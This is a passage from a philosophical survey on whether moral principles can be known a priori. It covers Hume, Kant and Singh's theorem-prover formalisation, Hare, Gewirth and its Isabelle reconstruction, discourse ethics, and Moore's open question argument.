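Hume also objects more generally to comparing morality with mathematics. He thinks the only relations we can reason about with certainty are resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions in quantity or number. All of these can hold between lifeless objects, so if wrongness were one of them, lifeless objects could do wrong. He asks opponents who have another relation in mind to say what it is.

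Hume describes an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops the parent tree and kills it. The oak caused the sapling's existence and the sapling caused the oak's destruction, just as when a child murders a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume concludes that people do not discover the wrongness of parricide by comparing relations. He makes the same argument about incest, which people condemn in humans but not in animals.

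One might object that a tree has no will. Hume answers that the will is only the cause of the killing. The child acts by choice and the sapling by the laws of matter, but the relation of killer to killed is the same. One might also object that animals lack the reasoning ability to see that incest is wrong. Hume thinks this is circular, because incest must already be wrong before reason can see that it is.

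Rationalists have a better reply to Hume's sapling argument than he allows. Wollaston's first proposition (in the Standard Ebooks text) is that only an intelligent and free agent can do moral good or evil, and Clarke made fitness depend on the "qualifications of persons". They could both say that a man who murders his mother stands in relations to her that no sapling has to an oak. He knows who she is, he intends her death, and he may have accepted twenty years of care from her. His intention is a relation to her as well as a cause of her death. A man who accidentally hits his mother with his car and a man who pushes his mother off a cliff both cause a death, but only the second intends it.

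The example of animals is no harder to answer. A rationalist can say that animals are unable to understand the facts that make incest wrong, such as what a sister is, rather than that they are unable to see that it is wrong. This explanation is not circular. Similarly, a dog cannot break a promise because it cannot make one, and nobody infers from this that broken promises are wrong only because people notice that they are.

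So the sapling does not refute the view that wrongness depends on relations. A stronger objection is Hume's simpler remark that no one has produced even one step of the promised demonstrations. We can include the son's knowledge and intentions in the description of what he did, but we still have to show that an act fitting that description is wrong. Comparing the ideas of *son*, *mother*, *intend* and *kill* does not seem to reveal any contradiction.

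Hume also argued that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason, because morality moves people to act and reason alone never does. Kant held that reason alone can move people to act. He also avoided Wollaston's mistake by looking for the contradiction in what a person wills rather than in a supposed clash between an act and a fact.

### A law for every rational being

Kant's argument that moral laws must be a priori comes at the start of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In the version that Chudnoff reconstructs, it goes roughly like this:

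1. A moral law holds with absolute necessity. "Do not lie" is not just a rule for human beings that other rational creatures could ignore.
2. So its authority cannot come from human nature or from the circumstances in which people happen to live.
3. It must come from practical reason, which all rational beings share.
4. Reason has special insight into its own rules. We can know the laws of logic a priori because they are the conditions for thinking at all, and moral principles are in the same way the conditions for using practical reason.
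5. So we can know basic moral principles a priori.

Line 5 does not follow from necessity alone, as the case of water shows, so Kant's argument relies on line 4. Kant is talking about the rules by which people *ought* to reason, and an experiment in which students reason badly does not show that logic is mistaken. So it is no objection to the argument that people are often wrong about how their own minds work and that psychologists can correct them by experiment.

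Line 3 is more doubtful. Kant rules out human nature and circumstances and takes practical reason to be what remains. Clarke would have said that fitness belongs to the nature of things. A sceptic would say that nothing remains, because no law has the authority that line 1 describes. Kant presents line 1 as part of the ordinary idea of duty, so it describes what a moral law would have to be like but does not show that any exist.

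Kant also had a practical motive for keeping experience out of ethics. He thought an act has moral worth when a person does it because it is a duty. He also thought that someone who derives that duty from facts about what people happen to want may be more easily corrupted.

If a moral law cannot take its content from what people want, Kant thought, it has to take it from the bare idea of a law for everyone. This leads to his Formula of Universal Law, which tells you to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. A *maxim* is the principle on which people understand themselves to be acting. (Hare and Alan Gewirth later looked for a related kind of inconsistency, in moral language and in agency respectively.) Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in taking a maxim to include the circumstances, the act and the goal.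 For a false promise, the test works like this:

1. State the maxim: when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get some easy money.
2. Imagine that everyone who is short of cash acts on it.
3. Work out what would happen. Lenders would find that such promises are worthless and stop making loans.
4. Ask whether you can will your maxim together with that world. You cannot, because nobody there can get money by promising to repay it.
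5. So it is wrong to act on the maxim.

The false promiser plans to borrow money and needs other people to go on keeping their word. A world without loans is possible, and it involves a contradiction only when you add your own plan to borrow money there. This argument does not depend on consequences. The test does not require that a single false promise would make the banks collapse, which it would not, and it does not matter whether a world without loans would be unpleasant.

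### Two kinds of contradiction

On the logical reading of the test, a maxim fails if the act becomes impossible when everyone does it. A false promise is possible only where people have a practice of promising, and that practice would not survive if everyone made false promises. This reading suits acts that depend on a convention, which killing does not. Singh discusses a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If every such mother did this, killing would be as possible as ever, so the logical reading does not show that she acts wrongly.

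The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in 1985 that the contradiction is a practical one. A maxim fails if it would no longer achieve its goal when everyone acted on it. Willing a maxim commits you to its goal, so you cannot rationally also will a world in which that goal cannot be achieved. The maxim of making a false promise to get money fails because the promise would bring in no money, whether or not it still counted as a promise. According to Singh, the mother's maxim fails too, because she wants to sleep and so wants to be alive, but if all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her.

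This is ingenious but hard to believe. The mother has already survived her childhood, so it is not obvious that the policy threatens her now. It also seems wrong to explain why killing children is bad by pointing to a danger to the killer. And the argument does not cover some other killers. Suppose a man wants his enemy dead and does not care what happens to himself. If everyone in his position killed their enemies, his enemy would still be dead, and acting on the maxim would have achieved his goal.

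The practical reading also seems to condemn some innocent plans. Suppose you leave for the beach at six in the morning to avoid the traffic. If everyone did that, the traffic would be at six and the plan would fail, but leaving early isn't wrong.

Singh sets eight tests for formal versions of Kant's principle, one of which is whether the version can condemn natural acts such as killing. The logic of obligation on its own passes none of the tests, Moshe Kroy's 1976 version passes two, and Singh's passes all eight. It is reasonable to prefer a version that condemns killing, but then we are using the wrongness of killing to choose the principle, so we can't also claim to have learnt from the principle that killing is wrong.

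### John Doe's maxim

A Kantian could say that the early riser's real maxim is to travel when the roads are quiet. Everyone could act on that, because if the roads were busy at six, people would pick other times. This reply is plausible, but it makes the verdict depend on how we word the maxim. Singh gives a similar example. Some critics of Kant worry that the test forbids a man to marry another man, since reproduction would stop if all men did this. Kantians reply that the proper maxim is about marrying the man one loves. But to see why that maxim is the proper one, you have to know a fact about society, that people generally marry for love.

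A wrong action can also pass the test if the rule behind it is worded narrowly enough. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" appears to pass, because a few lying John Does would not destroy anybody's trust. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection. The liar's name should be irrelevant, but to exclude it we need to know which circumstances are morally relevant, and that is a large part of what we hoped the test would tell us. Singh accepts this as a limitation of the formal system, which cannot identify the relevant circumstances on its own.

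The natural reply is that a maxim is the principle a person really acts on, not just any sentence that fits what they do. If John Doe would have told the same lie under another name, his name isn't part of his maxim. This reply rules out most excuses that people invent for the occasion, but it doesn't rule out the maxim of a sincere eccentric who believes that people born on 29 February are exempt from the rules, and who would stop lying if he found out that his birthday was 1 March. His birthday really is part of his maxim. To find out which principle people really act on, we also have to know what they would do in other circumstances, which we learn partly by observation.

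### The test in a theorem prover

Singh made Korsgaard's reading precise enough for a computer to work with, as a step towards machines that can reason about ethics. The program is Isabelle, which checks proofs and can also search for them. The underlying deontic logic can express that an act is obligatory in a given context. Slightly simplified, the definitions are these:

- A *maxim* is a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G.
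- A person *wills* the maxim if that person does A in every possible world where C holds.
- The maxim is *effective* for a person if G comes about exactly when that person wills it.
- The maxim is *not universalizable* if, when everyone wills it, it is not effective.
- *The Formula of Universal Law:* if a well-formed maxim is not universalizable, it is wrong to act on it.

The definition of willing leaves out the goal. So if one shopkeeper always gives the right change out of honesty and another does it to keep his customers, each counts as willing both maxims. This simplification is probably harmless for judging lies, but Kant used a very similar shopkeeper to explain why motives matter.

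Maxims must be well-formed because Singh discovered that the system is inconsistent without this condition. A maxim is badly formed if its circumstances already contain the act or the goal, as in "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Forbidding this maxim would require you not to eat breakfast in circumstances where you are eating breakfast, and the logic does not allow obligations to do the impossible. A single contradiction would ruin the whole system, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including that murder is obligatory. Singh had not found the restriction in the literature, but argues that it makes philosophical sense because a principle of doing X when doing X could never guide anyone.

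Singh also used a tool that searches for counterexamples, and it found one to the Formula of Universal Law in the original deontic logic. Kant's principle is therefore not a theorem of that logic, and Singh had to add it as an axiom. The tool then found a model in which all the axioms hold, so the enlarged system is consistent. Because Kant's principle is an axiom, Isabelle can show that a moral verdict follows from it and some further premises, but the proofs give us no reason to accept the principle itself.

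The proof that lying is wrong has the following structure:

1. To lie is knowingly to state a falsehood for a goal that requires somebody to believe it.
2. If everyone states a particular falsehood, no one believes it.
3. Suppose everyone wills the maxim of lying in the present circumstances. Then everyone states the falsehood.
4. So no one believes it, and the goal fails.
5. So the maxim is not universalizable, and by the Formula it is wrong to act on it.

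The result is different for jokes, because a joker may also say something false but aims to amuse people, which does not require them to believe it. Singh also gives a proof that you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door looking for his victim. Korsgaard explains this by saying that the murderer has to hide his intentions, so you are only lying to a liar. But according to a note on the proof, it does not use the common-sense assumptions taken from Korsgaard, because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. The proof therefore lends her explanation little support.

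### Do people stop believing liars?

Singh calls line 2 of the proof the convention of trust and describes it as the uncontroversial fact that we tend to believe people only if they are trustworthy. This sounds like a generalisation about human psychology, and it is neither a moral principle nor a rule of logic. The generalisation doesn't seem entirely reliable. In some countries, nearly every parent tells their children that Father Christmas brings the presents, and the children believe it for years.

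Read literally, though, the premise is closer to a truth about meanings. If *everyone* knowingly states the same falsehood, everyone knows it is false and nobody is left to deceive. We can work this out without studying human beings. But this reading does not cover the false promise, because the borrowers who make it are short of cash and the lenders they hope to deceive are not. To condemn the borrowers, we need the claim that lenders would learn what borrowers are like and stop trusting them.

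A Kantian might try to make this claim a priori as well, by stipulating that when everyone adopts a maxim, everyone knows it. Singh assumes something similar in the case of the murderer at the door, and calls it the heaviest of the assumptions there. A rational lender who knows that every borrower lies will not believe the next one, however gullible actual bankers are. This is a good reply, and it suits Kant's search for laws that bind all rational beings. But the test is now about a community of well-informed, rational people. A borrower could fairly ask why it matters that the plan would fail among them, when the actual lender is trusting and the plan would work.

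Alternatively, the Kantian can accept that the premise is empirical. Singh grants that each application of the system requires some factual knowledge, including knowledge of language and trust. The Formula of Universal Law might still be a priori, but the rule against false promises would not be a basic moral principle. It would hold because of how lenders react to liars, and it would not hold among creatures who forgot every lie by the next morning. If your duty to keep your promise about the dog has the same source, the principle behind it is what Väyrynen calls impure.

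## Can moral principles be derived from the logic of moral language or of action?

Kant's argument against false promises depends on an assumption about how lenders would react if every borrower lied. R. M. Hare looked for an argument without such an assumption. He thought the word "ought" itself limits what a person can consistently say, whether or not anyone else acts on the same rule.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare built his theory on two claims about moral words, one of which is that they are *prescriptive*. "You ought to stay with the dog" entails the command "Stay with the dog", so I cannot sincerely say it without wanting you to stay. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer thought moral statements merely express feelings, but Hare held that commands have a logic. For example, "Feed all the animals" and "the dog is one of the animals" together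 entail "Feed the dog".

The other claim is that moral words are universalizable, so I have to judge anyone in a relevantly similar position the same way I judge you. My rule can be as detailed as I like, but it cannot name anybody. "Always give true evidence on oath" is narrower than "always tell the truth", but both are universal in Hare's sense.

### The creditor who is also a debtor

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines that A owes money to B and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to collect their debts by putting debtors in prison, and B is thinking of doing this to A. The argument against him goes roughly as follows:

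1. B says, "I ought to put A in prison."
2. "Ought" is universalizable, so B must accept a rule such as "If this is the only way to collect a debt, the creditor ought to imprison the debtor".
3. The rule also applies to C, so C ought to put B in prison.
4. "Ought" is prescriptive, so B must accept the command "Let C put me in prison".
5. B does not want to go to prison, so he cannot sincerely accept this.
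6. So B has to give up line 1.

The argument still has some force even if B owes nothing, because his rule implies that he should go to prison if he is ever in A's situation, and he probably can't honestly accept that either.

This gives Hare a better answer to John Doe than Kant had. Doe's maxim let only people with his name lie for money. Hare can ask him to imagine that he has a different name and that someone called John Doe is lying to him. If he can't accept the lie in that case, he can't accept the maxim. Fitting a maxim to his actual circumstances doesn't help a person who has to imagine being in the other person's position.

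However, the argument shows only that B cannot sincerely say that he *ought* to imprison A, not that he ought not to imprison him. Hare admits that there may be nothing to say to B if he just says "I will put A in prison". The argument also depends on more than logic, because line 5 is a fact about what B wants.

Line 4 is also doubtful, because people often admit that they ought to do something and then do not even try. Hare replied that they may be psychologically unable to do it, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later granted that saying "I must" while doing the opposite is much odder than saying "I ought", but thought that "ought" aspires to the status of "must". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves unclear whether he was describing the word we have or recommending a stricter one. If he was recommending a stricter word, people who use the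 ordinary one are not committed to what follows from it.

Peter Geach raised a further problem in 1965. I can say "If you ought to stay with the dog, you ought to cancel the holiday" without telling you to do either. A command makes no sense after "if", so it is hard to see how "you ought to stay" could have the meaning of a command there. Hare answered that such sentences are more like rules of inference, which let us move from one prescription to another. Philosophers who share Hare's doubts about moral facts are still working on the problem.

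### The fanatic and the move to utilitarianism

Suppose B believes so strongly that debtors deserve to suffer that he would rather go to prison himself than see them treated leniently. Then he can accept line 4 and be consistent, even though his principle is cruel. Hare called such a person a *fanatic*, and in 1963 he admitted that the argument does not work against him.

Hare later tried to close this gap. The full version is in *Moral Thinking* (1981):

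1. When I say what ought to be done in a situation, I prescribe for everyone in it, whichever of them I might turn out to be.
2. To suppose that I am one of these people is to give weight to that person's preferences as if they were my own.
3. So I have to give weight to the preferences of everyone affected, with no extra weight for mine.
4. So I can accept only a rule that does best by all these preferences together, given how strong they are and how many people have them.

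Hare's theory is a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences rather than to produce happiness. It gives ideals no special status, so the fanatic's wish that debtors should suffer is weighed like any other preference. Letting it override other people's stronger wishes would be a kind of egoism. If A's wish to stay out of prison has a strength of ten and B's wish to see him there has a strength of three, A should stay free. B's wish would prevail only if its strength exceeded ten, which Hare thought possible but improbable.

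But there may be more than one B. Four people who each want A in prison with a strength of three together outweigh his preference, though none of them is a fanatic. Hare could reply that we do best to teach people firm principles against treating anyone like this. He distinguished *critical* thinking, which weighs all preferences, from the *intuitive* thinking we need in daily life because we are short of time and good at deceiving ourselves. He gave this answer to the case of a sheriff who could prevent a lynching by executing one suspect. Bernard Williams objected that nobody can see such a principle as both binding and a device for satisfying preferences.

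The argument relies mostly on line 2, which is not obviously a truth about language. I can imagine being Napoleon, who badly wanted to win at Waterloo, and still be glad that he lost. Hare held that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that when I suppose that I am Napoleon, I already prescribe, other things equal, that he should get what he wants. This is a strong claim about the meaning of a pronoun. Zeno Vendler, another critic, accepted that "I" may have no descriptive content, but insisted that this is separate from whether there is a self that could have been Napoleon.

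Line 3 also leaves open which preferences to count. Your neighbours may dislike what you eat, even if they never see you eat it. The pharaoh Cheops may have wanted a big funeral, though he would not be alive to experience it. Hare was inclined to count every preference. A utilitarian who counts only preferences about one's own experiences will reach different verdicts, yet both can use "ought" correctly.

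Hare did not think the logic of moral language could force a person to be moral, because someone who never makes moral judgements does not contradict himself. The Japanese army captured Hare at Singapore and made him work on the Burma railway. In an unpublished paper, he imagined trying to persuade a camp commander not to send sick men out to work. He would describe what the commander was choosing as fully as he could, but after that, he wrote, "I can only leave him to choose".

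### What every agent has to claim

You can give up the word "ought", but you can't so easily give up acting. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth therefore looked for moral commitments in action itself, in *Reason and Morality* (1978). A later volume of critical essays, *Gewirth's Ethical Rationalism*, includes one by Hare called "Do Agents Have to be Moralists?" Gewirth's answer was yes. His argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents it, runs roughly like this:

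1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard my purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which is to say that I have a right to them.
6. I have to claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must accept that all agents have the same right.

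Gewirth calls the resulting principle the *Principle of Generic Consistency*. It requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of the people their actions affect, as well as their own.

"Good" in line 2 only means worth achieving by the agent's own standards, and a burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense. Freedom means controlling what you do by your own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, education and self-esteem. It also includes not being the victim of theft or broken promises, because these reduce what a person is able to do. So if the argument works, leaving your friend's dog infringes one of your friend's rights.

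Lines 4 to 7 are all about what I must *hold*, given that I act, so Gewirth avoids the inference that Hume's law forbids, from the fact that I am an agent to the conclusion that I have rights. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, this means that even a successful argument would show only that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, not that they have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, because what a rational agent ought to do is whatever he is rationally justified in thinking he ought to do. That may be enough to answer a burglar, but not someone who wants to know whether the principle is true, because a belief that agents must hold could still be false. Similarly, a person who is deciding what to do may have to assume that several options are open to her, but this does not refute determinism.

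### From needing something to having a right to it

Most critics accept that agents need freedom and well-being, but attack line 5. The burglar needs the police to leave him alone, and he will be sorry if they don't, but these critics question whether he must also think that they ought to leave him alone.

Williams argued that an agent can want others not to interfere with him without claiming a right to this. Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's most persistent defender, sets out Williams's reasons in *Williams' False Dilemma*. My reasons for wanting you to leave me alone are not in themselves reasons for you to do anything. If wanting something were enough for a right to it, I would have to claim a right to the success of all my projects, since I want that too. I can also want you not to interfere while having no rule about interference and thinking it neither permitted nor forbidden.

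Alasdair MacIntyre objected that the idea of a right makes sense only in societies with a practice of recognising rights, just as a cheque is useless where there is no money. This objection is probably weaker, because line 5 requires only the thought that others ought not to interfere, and people can surely have that thought without any institution of rights. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, a 2020 restatement of Gewirth's argument for general readers, maintains that both MacIntyre and Williams misrepresented him.

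Beyleveld agrees that nothing about rights follows from what I want, and denies that Gewirth ever thought otherwise. His version of the argument starts from a rule of practical reasoning: if you need some means to achieve your purpose, you ought to take the means or give up the purpose. An agent, Albert, who rejected this rule would not understand what it is to do one thing for the sake of another. Albert therefore has to accept that he ought to defend his freedom and well-being, unless he is willing to damage his own ability to act. Beyleveld then adds Gewirth's principle that if Albert thinks, by some standard, that he ought to do something, he must think by the same standard that he ought to have whatever is necessary for doing it. Albert can't defend his freedom if another agent, Brenda, takes it away, so he must hold that she ought not to take it.

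This answers the points about wanting and about my other projects, because I need freedom for any project and do not need the success of any particular one. But it is less clear that it gives Albert a *right*. The burglar is again a useful comparison. Given his purpose, he ought to get in unheard, and for that he needs the householder to stay asleep. He could say that the householder "ought" to stay asleep, but he would only mean that his plan requires it, and the householder has no reason to care about the plan. Beyleveld says only that Brenda ought not to interfere *in order for Albert to achieve his purposes*, and he grants that it doesn't follow that she ought to refrain in order to achieve her own.

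He would reply that the burglar can give up burglary, while Albert can't give up being an agent and still ask what he ought to do. This difference shows that Albert must make the claim whatever his plans are, but it doesn't seem to change what the claim means. If the claim means only that Albert's purposes require Brenda to leave him alone, Williams can accept it.

### From my right to everyone's

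Suppose that Albert does have to claim a right. Gewirth argues that he can't claim it only for himself, on the ground that he is unusually clever, for instance. If cleverness is the ground of the right, Albert must admit that he would not have it if he were less clever. But every agent has to claim the right, clever or not, so Albert would have to claim it even then. He therefore can't make it depend on cleverness, or on anything else that an agent might lack. The ground must be that he is an agent, so he must grant the right to Brenda, who is also an agent.

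Williams accepted the last part of this. If agency is enough to give me a right, it is enough to give you one, "if enough is indeed enough". But he objected that the earlier steps had shown at most that each agent must make a claim on his or her own behalf, not that agency gives anyone a right. Albert can agree that Brenda would be just as rational in making her claim, as a chess player can agree that his opponent is right to attack him, and still see no reason to give way.

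Beyleveld tries to close this gap with what he calls the argument for mutual recognition. Albert has to defend his freedom simply because he is an agent. He must therefore regard agency as what gives his will authority over what happens to his person. Brenda has to defend her freedom for the same reason, so Albert must accept that her will has authority over her person. If he interferes with her, he substitutes his will for hers.

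An earthquake could also stop Brenda from defending her freedom. We would then say that she no longer had to defend it, because she couldn't, and not that the earthquake had denied her authority. Colin Davies suggested in 1975 that Albert could take the same view of his own interference. Beyleveld answers that Albert, unlike the earthquake, has a view about what he is doing. He can't consistently think that the matter is up to Brenda alone and also that it is up to him.

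That is true if "up to Brenda" means that other people must respect her decision. But the argument began with what Brenda must think when she considers her own purposes, and in that sense the decision can be up to her without limiting Albert. The move from my right to everyone's is therefore sound if line 5 establishes a genuine right. If line 5 establishes only what Albert's purposes require of Brenda, then line 7 establishes only that Brenda's purposes require the same of Albert, and an egoist already knows that.

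### A proof that a computer can check

Theorem provers are well suited to disputes about what follows from what. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) reconstructed Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, the program that Singh used for Kant. They wanted to find out whether the argument is valid, not to defend it. They explain their method in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019).

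Fuenmayor and Benzmüller needed a logic of obligation that stays consistent when somebody does wrong. For example, a person who has broken a promise ought to apologise, even though they ought to have kept it. Simple deontic logics handle such cases badly. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) formalises some data protection rules in one of these logics, together with a case in which someone has broken a rule. The premises were inconsistent, and the theorem prover derived an obligation to kill a woman called Mary. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore used a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones in which an obligation can depend on a condition, as the obligation to apologise depends on having broken the promise.

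They represented the a priori using David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I" and "now", in which a sentence is valid if it is true in every context in which someone could utter it. "I am here now" is true whenever anybody says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. A sentence can therefore be a priori in this sense without being a necessary truth, and they confirmed this by using the computer to find a counterexample to the inference from "a priori" to "necessary". The approach suits Gewirth's argument, which is about what anyone who acts must say in the first person.

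Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define an agent as someone who acts on some purpose. I have a *right* to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my having it. With these definitions, the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. I act on a purpose, so the purpose is good for me.
2. Freedom and well-being are necessary for any purpose, so they are good for me, and this is a priori.
3. So I ought to have freedom and well-being.
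4. So it ought to be possible for me to have them.
5. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my having them.
6. So I have a right to them.

Isabelle can check the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second. But Gewirth's stated premises were not enough to get from one end to the other, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply several more:

- *For line 3:* if it is a priori that something is good for an agent, then it ought to be the case, provided that it is possible.
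- *For line 4:* if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. Gewirth's argument relies on the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can", but that principle says only that the thing *is* possible. The amended version is closer to his own wording.
- *For line 5:* somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is not actually possible.
- *About agents:* anyone who is an agent is essentially one. This allows agents to recognise each other.
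- *About freedom and well-being:* every agent could have them and could lack them. The logic does not allow obligations to do what is impossible or unavoidable.

These premises are consistent, because a computer search found a model of all of them, with one individual and two possible worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues describe the faults in Gewirth's argument as minor, and they were easy to repair. But the repair to line 3 is the step from value to obligation that Williams refused to take. The comments in the proof file describe this premise as the weakest that the two researchers could find for the purpose, which suggests that the argument needs a premise like it.

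The premise is also stronger than anything in Beyleveld's defence. Beyleveld's "ought" is relative to Albert's purposes, while the formula in Isabelle does not specify whose purposes an obligation serves. The formula also covers every agent from every point of view, so anyone who accepts it has to accept that what is a priori good for Brenda ought to be the case, even if it is good for no one else. The step from my right to everyone's is then easy. In April 2019 the researchers added a proof of a stronger theorem, in which each agent recognises the rights of all the others. They say that the generalisation relies on no universal moral principle. That is true of the step itself, but the premise for line 3 looks very much like such a principle, since an egoist would accept it, at most, about himself.

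The premise for line 5 also has the odd consequence that if an incurable disease makes it impossible for me to be well, somebody must be interfering with my well-being. A more careful definition of interference might avoid this, but the proof would then need to change.

So the repaired argument is valid, but whether it is sound depends on premises that a theorem prover can't assess. The exercise is still useful because a critic can no longer just complain that the argument goes wrong somewhere between needs and rights, but has to reject at least one of a short list of premises.

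The formalization grew partly out of a proposal about artificial intelligence. In 2014 the mathematician András Kornai suggested that Gewirth's principle could restrain very capable AI systems. He argued that a system that recognised itself and human beings as agents would be logically committed to respecting human rights. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) restate the idea and argue that the restraint would become stronger as systems became more rational, though they say that much of it is still a research plan. Even if the argument were sound, a system would still have to act on the conclusion, a difficulty they discuss using the example of a person who knows he shouldn't have the cheesecake.

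### Arguments from the act of arguing

An egoist who debates with Gewirth is arguing as well as acting. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, writing mainly from the 1970s on, thought that moral commitments were better sought in arguing than in acting generally. They relied on the *performative contradiction*, in which what I say conflicts with something I take for granted in saying it. "I do not exist" is an example, since it could be true of me at some other time but not while I am asserting it.

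Apel and Habermas argued that serious discussion has rules that work in the same way. If I say I convinced you by threatening you, I have misunderstood what it is to convince someone. If I offer you reasons, I accept that you may question them and bring up your own interests, and that only the better argument should decide between us. Habermas hoped to derive from such rules the moral principle that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences if it were generally followed. Apel thought this gave ethics an ultimate foundation, but Habermas regarded any list of the rules as a hypothesis that might need correction.

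Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an economist who had studied under Habermas, used the method in the late 1980s to defend private property. He reasoned that I must have exclusive control of my own body to argue, and that in trying to persuade you I recognise your control of yours. He concluded that anyone who argues against self-ownership presupposes it. Hoppe extended the argument to land and goods, since nobody could live long enough to argue without using them.

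But I can control something without owning it. A slave can argue with his master about slavery, and the master can listen and reply. The master has to leave the slave free to speak while they talk, but he does not have to believe that the slave has a right to speak, or that the slave will still be free to speak tomorrow.

Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian podcaster, offers a popular version in his self-published book *Universally Preferable Behaviour*. He argues that if you correct a mistake of mine, you assume that truth is better than error for everybody, not just that you happen to prefer it. In his view, anyone who argues that no behaviour is universally preferable therefore shows a preference for a universal standard. He concludes that such standards exist and proposes to test moral rules the way scientists test theories. A rule must be universal, be logically consistent and fit the evidence,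 and simpler rules are better.

He applies the test to a rule that forbids murder but exempts soldiers, and compares it to a theory on which some rocks fall down and others fall up. This confuses universal rules with general ones, the mistake Hare warned against. The same laws make stones fall and helium balloons rise, because their circumstances differ. A rule about when soldiers may kill could likewise apply to everyone. It might be a bad rule, but we would have to show this in some other way.

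Molyneux also argues that nobody can consistently approve of theft. In his view, a thief treats property rights as invalid when he takes your wallet and as valid when he wants to keep it. But the thief may want to keep the wallet without claiming a right to it. He contradicts himself if he claims that right, and we have no more reason to think he must claim it than we had in Gewirth's case.

Molyneux's main evidence for universally preferable behaviour is that all cultures prohibit acts such as murder and theft. He adds that every sane person believes in moral rules of some kind. This is evidence about what people believe, and elsewhere in the same chapter he says that principles are not democratic.

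The main objection to all these arguments is that the rules of debate bind people only as participants in a debate. Perhaps I can't deny the rules while I am arguing with you, but I can stop arguing, and what I do afterwards doesn't contradict anything I said. Molyneux comes close to conceding this when he writes that "preferential behaviour can only be binding if the goal is desired". On this account, someone who does not want to reach the truth with you has no reason to follow the rules for reaching it.

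Habermas replied that nobody can live among other people for long without giving and asking for reasons. He is probably right, but he also acknowledged that the rules we can't avoid in discussion do not automatically govern what we do outside it. People can also choose whom they argue with. A group of slaveholders might discuss the treatment of slaves honestly, let every slaveholder speak, and never ask a slave. To fault them, we need the premise that they owe the slaves a hearing, and they have not accepted that premise by talking to one another.

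## Are some moral claims true in virtue of their concepts?

Hare and Gewirth tried to derive moral conclusions from very little, such as the grammar of "ought" or the fact that people act for purposes. Particular moral concepts may provide a richer starting point. Perhaps anyone who understands "promise" and "wrong" can see that it is wrong to abandon your friend's dog after promising to look after it, just as anyone who understands "fortnight" can see that a fortnight is longer than a week. If so, the conceptual version of Hume's law is false and at least some moral claims are analytic. The most famous attempt to rule this out is G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903).

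### Moore's open question

Suppose a hedonist proposes that "good" simply means "pleasant". Moore would object as follows:

1. If "good" meant "pleasant", then to ask whether something pleasant is good would be to ask whether something pleasant is pleasant.
2. Nobody who understands the word needs to ask whether something pleasant is pleasant.
3. But you can understand both words and still wonder whether something pleasant, such as the pleasure of watching a rival fail, is good.
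4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore thought every other definition would fail in the same way, including more elaborate ones such as "what we desire to desire". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Sidgwick had already used a version of the argument in passing, and it works equally well for words like "right" and "duty".

Shackel (2021) points out that Moore's open question argument is part of a longer argument by elimination. Either good is complex and we could define it by listing its parts, or the word "good" is meaningless, or good is simple. Moore used the open question against the first option. He rejected the second by asking readers to notice that, when they wonder whether pleasure is good, they are wondering about more than whether it is pleasant. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that cannot be defined.

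The best-known weakness of the argument is that an identity can be true and still seem open, as "water is H2O" once did. So a hedonist can admit that "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning and still hold that goodness is the same property as pleasantness. But this reply doesn't help someone who wants moral truths to be analytic, because "water is H2O" isn't analytic either.

A better objection is that competent speakers can be slow to recognise a correct definition. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves long before anyone defined continuity precisely in the nineteenth century. A mathematician could have asked whether a function that met the new definition was *really* continuous, and the question would have felt open even if the definition captured exactly what mathematicians had meant all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the argument's appeal with the "paradox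 of analysis", the puzzle that a successful definition ought to seem uninformative.

Conceptual truths also don't have to be definitions. Everything crimson is red, but nobody would define "red" as "crimson". Even if Moore was right that we can't define "wrong", it could still be a conceptual truth that torturing people for fun is wrong. In *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori* (2021), Paul Boghossian concludes that a modified version of Moore's argument works against reductive definitions of moral terms, but he thinks we need a separate argument to show that merely understanding a moral principle is not enough to justify believing it.

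### Ayer's way out

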